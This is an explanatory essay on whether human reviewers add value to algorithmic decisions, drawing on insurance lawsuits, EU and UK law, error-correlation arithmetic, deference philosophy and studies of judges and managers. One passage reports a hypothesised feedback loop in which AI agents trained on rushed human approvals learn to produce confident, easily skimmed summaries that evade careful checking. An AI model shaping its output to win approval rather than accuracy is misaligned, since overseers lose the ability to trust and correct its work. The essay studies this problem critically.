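A person may follow an AI's recommendations out of habit, but an employer can also make compliance part of the job. Plaintiffs allege that an employer did this in a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group. The tool compares a patient with past patients to predict, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The patients in the case had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US government's health insurance for older people.

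The *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which describes the reporting by the news site STAT that first exposed the practice, calls the 1 per cent an overall target. If the target applied to the average, an employee could have given one patient an extra week only if others left early. A nurse with excellent judgement working under such a rule would produce the same record as Jonas.

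UnitedHealth disputes this account. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly people such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to plan the patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs care.

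Even by the company's account, the prediction can influence when someone asks whether a patient's care should end, though that is very different from deciding the answer. A physician who judged the patient's records without regard to the prediction would still be a real check, but whether the physicians did so is a question of fact.

No court has yet answered this question. A judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let two contract claims continue, because UnitedHealth had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether anyone designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of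 the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations, which would probably contain any evidence of a 1 per cent rule.

UnitedHealth Group still denied the paragraph about the targets in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and pointed out that the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had not certified a class. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

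Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the 90 per cent error rate often quoted for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit. It is the alleged share of denials that were reversed when patients appealed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied to all denials. But with so few appeals, most wrong denials would go undetected.

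In July 2023, patients sued another insurer, Cigna, in a federal court in California over the time its doctors spent reviewing claims. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) lists the case among those to follow. According to the complaint, as Potter reports it, a system called PxDx let the doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Cigna has said publicly that PxDx checks the codes on common, low-cost procedures against the company's published policies. It was still fighting the case in September 2026.

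Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors' signatures are not evidence of what they thought about each patient. Cigna's description might still justify the denials, because matching one code against a list needs no medical judgement, but in that case a doctor's signature adds nothing to the match.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

Legislators and courts have had to describe a real review in terms that fit Marta but not Jonas. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

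If a signature were enough, any bank could avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having Jonas sign them. The Schufa ruling of December 2023 limits this by treating the score itself as the decision whenever a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract.

The ruling gives no threshold for "strongly", and one can't be derived from how closely outcomes match scores. If the score is good, Marta's refusals will match it almost as closely as Jonas's. A lender that wanted to show that its staff make the decisions would need evidence of how they reach them, such as files where an officer departed from the score because of something the score left out.

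Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has said in guidance that reviewers must weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

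That comes close to requiring evidence responsiveness. Jonas would clearly fail. Elif would probably fail too on the files she doesn't read, even if her policy gave customers more accurate decisions than reading every file would. The test protects a person's interest in having someone consider their case, which is separate from the accuracy of the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the systems. The design must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU legislators have agreed to postpone these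 duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a modest demand, since Jonas could complete training on it, pass the quiz and go back to confirming red lights. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act's focus on providers neglects causes of the bias in the workplace, and question whether the Act should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This makes the two people independent of each other, but both may start from the machine's match.

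Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The rules then create a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed or contested algorithm because a clerk will supposedly catch its mistakes, and when the clerk misses one, the blame falls on the clerk instead of on the agency or the company that sold the software. On this view, Jonas's signature does harm because it makes the system look safer than it is.

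Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the agency's case.

Defenders of oversight can reply that a rule which often fails may still be worth having. Without a reviewer, the man with the severance pay would have had nobody to show his agreement to. The AI Act also requires risk management, suitable data and adequate accuracy, so it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone. Some reviewers also catch errors. The radiologists in the World Economic Forum's example seldom overrode their tool, but were usually right when they did.

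This is a better reply to the suggestion that human review is worthless than to Green, who asks for proof that a particular review works. Both sides could accept as proof that reviewers accept clearly fewer wrong recommendations than right ones. But Article 14, the Schufa test and the UK's definition don't expressly require an organisation to measure that difference, so a bank could employ Jonas for years without finding out whether his reviews work.

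## What an independent check adds

Suppose a bank's software makes yes-or-no recommendations on 10,000 loan applications and gets 500 of them wrong. Nadia, a loan officer, reads every file and writes down her verdict before she sees the recommendation. She gets 10 per cent wrong, twice the software's rate, but her errors are independent of its errors, so she is wrong on 10 per cent of the files it gets right and 10 per cent of those it gets wrong.

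Nadia therefore shares 50 of the software's 500 errors and reaches the right answer on the other 450. She also gets 950 files wrong that the software got right. The two disagree on 1,400 files.

The value of those disagreements depends on how the bank resolves them. It could send them to adjudication, a further check that settles each one. If adjudication always found the right answer, only the 50 shared errors would remain. If the bank instead gave Nadia the last word, it would have her 1,000 errors, twice as many as the software makes alone.

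Her colleague Oskar sees the recommendation before he opens the file, which biases him towards the software's answer. He is wrong on 60 per cent of the 500 files the software gets wrong, but on only 3 per cent of the other 9,500.

| | Nadia (judges first) | Oskar (sees the recommendation first) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the software | 1,400 | 485 |
| Errors left if the reviewer has the last word | 1,000 | 585 |
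| Errors left after perfect adjudication | 50 | 300 |

Oskar is much more accurate than Nadia, but he misses six times as many of the software's errors. A bank that lets its reviewers decide should prefer Oskar, although with these numbers it would do even better by following the software. If the bank has a good adjudicator, it should prefer Nadia, and ranking its reviewers by accuracy would lead it to choose the wrong one.

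### Who settles the disagreements

Real adjudicators make mistakes. If a third officer gets 10 per cent of the disputed files wrong, the bank makes 190 errors with Nadia and about 349 with Oskar. Nadia keeps her advantage until the adjudicator is wrong on about 27 per cent of disputed files. Above about 32 per cent, the bank would do better to follow the software without Nadia or the adjudicator. An adjudicator could plausibly have an error rate that high, because the disputed files include the strangest ones.

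Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, studied this arrangement. A person and a machine decide separately, their verdict stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. If each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the machine are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the machine is right and the second person agrees with it. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.95, accuracy is 98.1 per cent, which corresponds to the 190 errors above. By the same formula, software that makes fewer than about 122 errors in 10,000 is more accurate alone than with two people of Nadia's ability.

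Berger and colleagues then applied the procedure to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. It was 2 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements, but it was less accurate than the machine alone on all six datasets. The machines were better than the individual people, and the two tended to make the same mistakes. Berger and colleagues still recommend the procedure where law or public trust requires a human to approve every decision, though such a requirement is not evidence that the reviewer improves accuracy.

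The example also counts all errors equally. A bank may lose far more from making a bad loan than from refusing a good one, and a hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one cancer. In such cases, the institution should weigh the two kinds of error separately, and a reviewer who makes more errors in total may do less damage.

### When errors go together

Nadia's 50 shared errors come from multiplying two error rates, 10 per cent and 5 per cent. This works only if the errors are independent. In general, if the reviewer's error rate is h, the machine's is m, and φ is the correlation between their errors:

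P(both wrong) = hm + φ√(h(1 − h)m(1 − m))

The second term is the covariance, which measures how much more often the two are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. For Nadia, the correlation φ is 0. For Oskar, multiplying the error rates gives about 29 expected shared errors, but there are 300, which corresponds to a φ of about 0.53.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 per cent. It multiplies their miss rates, 20 per cent and 30 per cent, to conclude that the pair would miss only 6 per cent. This calculation assumes that their errors are uncorrelated, although the paper does say that weakly correlated errors make such pairs effective. With a correlation of 0.4, the pair would miss about 13 per cent.

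A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, at least on hard tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a chatbot was being deceptive. The human verdict on each question was the most common answer of three people. Working without AI assistance, people were right on 62.5 per cent of questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. Both were wrong on 22 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors were independent. On the questions held back for testing, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, while the correlation between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini was 0.60, so people were a better second opinion than another model.

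If Nadia's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the software's, she would miss about 318 of its 500 errors, more than Oskar does, without ever having seen a recommendation first. (A correlation measured on questions that people get wrong more than a third of the time may not carry over to easier work.)

Shi and colleagues also gave some people AI assistance, and the results resemble the difference between Nadia and Oskar. In one version, the AI divided the question into parts and drafted answers to most of them. Overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. In another, people saw three possible answers in random order, with a short argument for each. Overall accuracy barely changed, but accuracy on the questions the model got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers could not confirm that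 they had assigned people to these conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

The same study shows how much depends on adjudication. Someone who always knew whether to believe the unaided people or Sonnet would have scored 78 per cent, nearly 13 points better than Sonnet alone. Shi and colleagues tried to capture this gain with programs that chose between the two answers, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing, even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 points worse than using the better of the two sources throughout. Unlike these programs, a bank's adjudicator can look for new evidence, for example by phoning an applicant's former employer.

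### Counting the same evidence twice

In many workplaces nobody adjudicates. The reviewer sees the recommendation, combines it with their own view and decides. They can then make the mistake economists call correlation neglect, treating two overlapping sources of evidence as if they were independent.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that shows how much independence is worth. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of the people who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 per cent, because healthy people are so much more common. If both flag the patient independently, the chance is 83.1 per cent.

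If the AI's flag only repeats what the doctor saw on the same X-ray, it adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who mistook the flag for independent confirmation would put the chance at 83.1 per cent and might start treatment.

Amin and colleagues, and Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this mistake mathematically. Both treat evidence as a pool of separate clues, some known to the person and some to the machine. The overlap is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. A perfect reasoner would discount the shared clues, so could never do worse with the machine's advice than without it. A person who neglects the overlap adds the machine's evidence to their own at full weight, counting the shared clues twice.

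This produces three regions: in one the pair is most accurate, in another the person alone, and in the third the machine alone. Kong and colleagues' model covers yes-or-no decisions. For a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, as Nadia is, and who trusts the machine fully but neglects the overlap entirely, their formulas give these boundaries:

| Share of the machine's clues the person already has | Person alone is best | Pair is best | Machine alone is best |
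|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Never | Machine accuracy up to about 95% | Above about 95% |
| Nine tenths | Below about 87% | About 87% to 91% | Above about 91% |
| All | Below 90% | Never (a tie at 90%) | Above 90% |

When a weak machine's evidence overlaps heavily with the person's, the person does better alone, because double-counting the shared evidence does more harm than the few new clues do good. A strong machine has enough evidence to do better alone, because the person's double-counting would make its answer worse. The pair does best when the machine's strength is between these extremes, and this range narrows as the overlap grows. Amin and colleagues model numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no decisions and find the same three regions, but in their model the range where the pair does best disappears before the overlap is complete.

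In these models, whether more trust helps depends on how good the machine is. A person who gives the machine less weight also counts the shared clues less heavily, so a weak machine does them less harm, but they also make less use of a strong machine's good advice.

Kong and colleagues tested their model on data from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions, saw a chatbot's response and then answered again. The 315 people in their sample improved from 61 to 82 per cent correct. With the stronger chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, people reached 85 per cent, but GPT-4o alone would have scored 88. People's main mistake was to give the chatbot only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data were enough to rule out that people ignored the overlap completely, but not to determine how much of it they noticed.

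That is weak support for correlation neglect as an explanation of what goes wrong when people use AI. The test was also weak, because people can double-count only the evidence they share with the AI, and the estimated overlap was just 7 per cent for GPT-4o and 13 per cent for Meta's Llama. A loan officer who reads the same file as the software probably shares far more evidence with it. If the models are right, the officer adds most by finding information the software doesn't have, such as the severance agreement.

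### Estimating how often the machine is wrong

Independent verdicts also help an organisation estimate how many errors nobody has found. The mathematician George Pólya suggested the method in the 1970s for two people proofreading the same text, and *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that it works. If one proofreader finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and both find *c* of the same errors, the total number of errors is roughly *ab/c*. The fraction *c/b* is the share of the second person's finds that the first person also made. It estimates the share of all errors that the first person finds, so dividing *a* by it gives an estimate of the total.

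Suppose the bank has a second reviewer as good as Nadia, who also judges first and whose errors are independent of hers. Adjudication confirms that each reviewer catches 450 of the software's errors, and that 405 of these are caught by both. The estimated total is 450 × 450 ÷ 405 = 500, which is correct. Together they found 495, so the bank knows that about five errors remain, but not which files they are in.

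The method fails if the reviewers tend to notice the same errors. Oskar and a colleague who works as he does would each catch 200 errors. If both noticed mainly the glaring ones, 160 might be the same, and the bank would estimate 250 errors in total, half the true number. In *Multi-Agent Screening*, a study of AI agents that pass items to a human assessor, Chang and Zhang (2026) proved that when checkers tend to find the same items, the method gives only a lower limit on what they missed. They also showed that agreement alone can't establish whether a consensus is right, however many agents agree.

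Chang and Zhang's remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged. This method requires no assumptions about how the checkers' errors are related. The bank would expect to find about 6 errors if it rechecked 1,000 of the files on which Nadia and the software agreed, and about 32 if it rechecked 1,000 of those on which Oskar and the software agreed. The extra readings cost money, and most will find no errors.

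The people doing the rechecking must also work without seeing the recommendations. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations, some of them with suggestions from an AI model. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident. AI models scored significantly higher when judged against these assisted labels than against labels people had made alone. The task was subjective, so the assisted labels weren't necessarily wrong. But a bank whose auditors saw the recommendations first would risk overestimating its software's accuracy in the same way.

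### Approvals as training data

The last benefit arises only if the machine learns from its reviewers. The rule-based German lending systems don't, but developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a sign of success.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how human oversight could weaken with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves and ask a person to approve some of them. A tired person approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads well. If the developer treats those approvals as evidence of good work, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version's work is then harder to check carefully, people approve it even more readily, and those approvals go back into training. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever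 approval is not a reliable sign that the work is correct.

In the bank's case, training on Nadia's verdicts would tend to correct the software's mistakes, because she objects to nine in ten of them. Oskar approves six in ten of the mistakes. If that rate holds for a particular kind of mistake, training on his verdicts would reward the software for repeating it. Judged only by the number of errors, though, Nadia's verdicts would look like the worse training data, since 1,000 of them are wrong and only 585 of Oskar's are.

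Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could be a feedback loop, but they don't measure it in a deployed system. Its strength would depend on how much weight a developer gives approvals compared with other evidence, such as whether the borrower repaid. They want developers to audit approvals against independent measures of how well people are checking before relying on those approvals for training.

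## When a reviewer should defer to a more accurate machine

When Nadia and the bank's software disagree, she is right only about a third of the time. With nobody to settle their disagreements, the bank would do better if she deferred to the software, even when she has read the file carefully.

Philosophers discuss much the same problem about human experts. Suppose your doctor is more reliable than you on medical questions. You could weigh the doctor's opinion together with your own, or drop your own and adopt the doctor's.

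### The track-record argument

The main reason for dropping your own opinion is the track-record argument. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, attributes it to the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski and extends it to machines. Applied to a loan officer, it goes roughly like this:

1. On this class of file, the software is right more often than the officer.
2. The officer cannot tell which files are the exceptions.
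3. Mixing in a weaker judgement makes the result less accurate.
4. So the officer should replace their own judgement with the software's.

Lange calls the conclusion "AI Preemptionism". On this view, the output of a reliable AI system replaces the user's own reasons for or against a claim rather than adding to them.

Arithmetic supports the argument for deferring. Suppose the software is right on 95 per cent of files and the officer on 90 per cent. If the officer follows their own judgement on one file in five, with no insight into which files to choose, accuracy falls from 95 to 94 per cent. Without that insight, following their own judgement on any other share of files would also be less accurate than using the software alone. Elif reasons this way about salaried customers.

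Lange sees the appeal of the view but rejects it. Whether a reviewer should follow the view depends on whether its premises are true of that reviewer's work.

### More accurate at what?

A machine can be better than the experts in one hospital and worse in another. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* (Langius-Wiffen, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) compared the output of Aidoc's tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs with reports that radiologists had written without the tool. On scans of 3,316 patients in Utrecht, the tool made 25 errors and the radiologists made 69.

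An earlier study tested the same tool on 1,202 patients at three other hospitals. The tool caught slightly more clots than the radiologists but raised many more false alarms. Based on the published rates, the tool made about 57 errors and the radiologists about 28. A radiologist at those hospitals who deferred because of the Utrecht results would have made more mistakes, so a hospital needs figures from its own patients.

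The tool also checks only for clots. A radiologist reading the same scan may notice an infection or a tumour, and the tool's record on clots is no reason to defer to it on those.

Predicting accurately is different from recommending the right action. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, which American judges use to decide whether to release people before trial. It suggests that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. Such a tool could accurately predict who will miss a court date and still recommend too much detention, because the right recommendation also depends on how bad it is to lock up someone who would have turned up.

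Judges sometimes depart from a tool for reasons that don't dispute its prediction, such as a belief that youth calls for leniency. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a tool in Virginia that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, but they often didn't. The same freedom can also do harm. In Kentucky, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

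Judging which of two parties is more accurate also requires an answer key, and the experts who write it make mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. When a model is this accurate, a mismatch between its answer and the key may be due to an error in the key.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined older, expert-written tests. In one set of 230 questions, it attributed 86 of 98 audited rejections to faults in the test, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model. In another set, 30 of the 50 questions were faulty, and correcting them raised one model's average score from 61 to 87 per cent. A marker who blamed the model for every mismatch with the answer key would have been wrong most of the time.

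Nobody had to defer in these cases, because a physicist could redo the calculation and see who was right. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can sometimes do the checking. It tests each step of a proof, written in a formal language, against the rules of logic. Once Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician's hunch that a step looks wrong is very weak evidence of an error. The mathematician still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

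A reviewer of loan files or bail hearings has no such check on the day of the decision, and has to judge whether this is one of the cases the machine gets wrong.

### Broken legs

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a recognisable exception. Suppose a formula predicts that a certain professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight. You then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. You should ignore the formula, even if for years it has predicted the professor's evenings better than you have.

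The broken-leg example shows that the officer in the track-record argument can sometimes recognise the exceptions. The severance agreement in the loan file is the same kind of fact as the broken leg. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly gives errors in the data and unusual facts about the case as grounds for letting a judge override a rule.

But almost every case has something unusual about it. The broken leg is convincing because the fact is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and its effect on the prediction is obvious. The severance agreement meets all three conditions.

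Suppose instead that an applicant seemed evasive on the phone. The software lacks this information too, but the officer may have misread the applicant's manner, and probably doesn't know how much more often evasive people default. An officer who overrides the software for this reason is again relying on their own, less accurate judgement.

### When a weaker judgement still helps

Mixing in a weaker judgement doesn't always lower accuracy. With numerical estimates it can raise it.

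Suppose the software's estimates of what customers can safely borrow typically miss by €10,000, and a loan officer's typically miss by €20,000. Neither set of estimates tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The best combined estimate gives the officer's figure a fifth of the weight and typically misses by about €8,900. The officer is much less accurate than the software but still improves the result, because the officer's errors partly cancel out the software's.

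The benefit shrinks as their errors become more alike. If "typical error" means the standard deviation, the reviewer's estimate deserves some positive weight only when:

correlation between their errors < machine's typical error ÷ reviewer's typical error

In this example the limit is 0.5. At that correlation the officer's figure adds nothing, and the officer should simply adopt the software's.

When the officer and the software disagree about a yes-or-no question, the decision has to follow one of them, because it can't move a fifth of the way towards the officer's view. Without further information, it should follow the more accurate one. The officer can still improve the decision by knowing something about the case, such as how clear-cut it is or what the software left out.

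### The total-evidence reply

Critics of preemptionism, including the philosophers Jennifer Lackey and Christoph Jäger, hold that an authority's opinion should carry a lot of weight but not replace a person's own reasons. Lange applies this total-evidence view to AI.

One reason for reviewers to judge independently is that authorities miss things. Lange worries that people who know how accurate a system is will assume it has already accounted for whatever they know. An officer who finds the severance agreement, for example, might assume that the software's assessment had included it too.

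Lackey objects that people who have learned to trust a bad authority cannot recognise that it is bad if they set their own reasons aside. Lange thinks the problem is worse with AI, which usually shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might make a user suspicious. Jäger and others object that people who set their own reasons aside may be left with only a verdict. A doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis this way may be unable to say what supports it.

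Lange's own rule is to defer by default to a system that has shown itself to be more reliable, but to withhold or reconsider that deference on any of four grounds:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated, as when a bank uses software tested on salaried customers to assess a farm.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
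- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

This view is closer to preemptionism than its name suggests. When none of the four grounds applies, the officer accepts the recommendation, just as a preemptionist would. A preemptionist could also accept much of the list by saying that a system has no authority over a farm if nobody has tested it on farms. In practice, though, Lange's officer has to keep looking for reasons not to defer, which means reading the file. Lange counts this as an advantage because it keeps people's skills in use and gives them a real part in oversight, but it also takes up the time that Elif saves.

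The ground about independent reasons is too broad. It requires only that the system plausibly overlooked something, not that the reviewer knows how much weight it deserves, so an applicant's evasive manner would satisfy it as easily as the severance agreement. Reviewers should also be careful with disagreement from another AI, since models from different companies often share mistakes.

Few current systems meet Lange's standards for default deference. The closest are narrow medical imaging tools that have gone through rigorous clinical tests and give doctors a way to question odd results.

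### Thinking for other people's benefit

A reviewer may have a reason not to defer even when deferring would make them more accurate. In *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, Dellsén asks why anyone should work out an answer when they could ask somebody at least as reliable. Zagzebski has argued that preferring your own conclusion in that situation is incoherent, because you trust yourself more than the other person without a reason to.

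Dellsén rejects two popular replies. The first is that we must think for ourselves to understand. Dellsén answers that a student can understand how an epidemic spreads by following a teacher's explanation, without questioning whether the teacher is right. The second is that independent thinking produces disagreement, which leads to the truth. But a community can be evenly divided even when only two members think for themselves and everyone else copies one of them. Disagreement can also waste decades, as Dellsén thinks it did in a long dispute between two German schools of vision research.

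Dellsén argues that experts should think for themselves because other people rely on their agreement. About 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. Their agreement is good evidence because so many of them assessed the question themselves. If nearly all of them had accepted the word of a small, powerful group, their agreement would give the public no more evidence than that group's word alone.

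The same applies to loan officers. Suppose three officers are each right 90 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and good and bad applicants are equally common. If all three approve an applicant, the odds that they are right are 729 to 1. If they have all copied software that is right 95 per cent of the time, the odds are 19 to 1, although each officer is now more accurate than before. (Real officers' errors overlap, so the true advantage would be smaller.)

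Dellsén applies this only to people whom others consult as experts. A bank that treats an officer's signature as a second opinion is consulting the officer as an expert. But unlike a climate scientist, the officer is also deciding whether somebody gets a loan, and a customer whom Nadia wrongly refuses gains nothing from her helping to make the group more reliable.

The bank can avoid this conflict by collecting Nadia's independent opinion without having to act on it. She can record that she would refuse the loan, and the software's approval still stands unless someone with better evidence settles the disagreement.

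### Managers and judges who overrode

Economists have studied whether people in hiring and in the courts recognise exceptions well enough to override a machine.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception when a manager hired, say, a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. Their data covered about 91,000 hires by 445 managers after the test was introduced.

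Half of the workers in these jobs whose departure was on record had stayed 99 days or less, so the companies cared a great deal about how long people remained. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, with job tenures 6 to 7 per cent shorter for a one-standard-deviation increase in a manager's exception rate.

Hoffman and colleagues checked whether these managers simply had weak green applicants to choose from. They compared workers hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants from the same pool whom the manager passed over at first and hired later. The passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and about 4 per cent longer than the yellows, though the estimate for yellows was imprecise. Some of the companies also had data on output per hour, which gave no sign that the exceptions worked faster.

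The data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been second choices, hired after a green applicant said no. The result held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where such second choices are less likely. It shows that managers who made many exceptions tended to choose worse, but not that every exception was a mistake.

Bail decisions allow a more direct comparison between judges and the machine. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. By law, these judges may consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. They overrode about 12 per cent of recommendations to release and over half of recommendations to detain.

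A lenient judge will see more released defendants get into trouble than a strict one, even if both predict equally well. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. The researchers couldn't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but because the court assigned cases more or less at random, they could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

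On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent were no better than chance at choosing when to override it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the group that outperformed the algorithm is about six people.

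The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on its measures. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to warning signs that court staff had noted. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and the successful ones put more on mental health, drug use and money.

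Nearly all the judges could have cited Lange's ground of independent reasons, because they all had facts that the algorithm didn't use. Only a few knew which of those facts mattered. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn more. Judges with more time might do better.

### People and machines in experiments

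Laboratory studies give a similar picture on average. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23.

When people were better than the AI to start with, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54).

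One experiment in the collection shows both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves, which would explain the pattern, though the pooled results don't test it directly.

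Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison. Removing outliers reduced the loss to −0.20. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but case-by-case review doesn't divide the work this way.

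These averages cover whole tasks, not just overrides, and many participants were students or online workers. The standard is also demanding, because an organisation has to measure both the people and the machine to know which is better. Still, the averages are evidence against the common assumption that adding a person to a more accurate machine must make it safer.

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors applied this to medicine in the journal *JAMA*. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), they argued that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. They cited a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. They acknowledged that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases. Two of them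 have business interests in medical AI.

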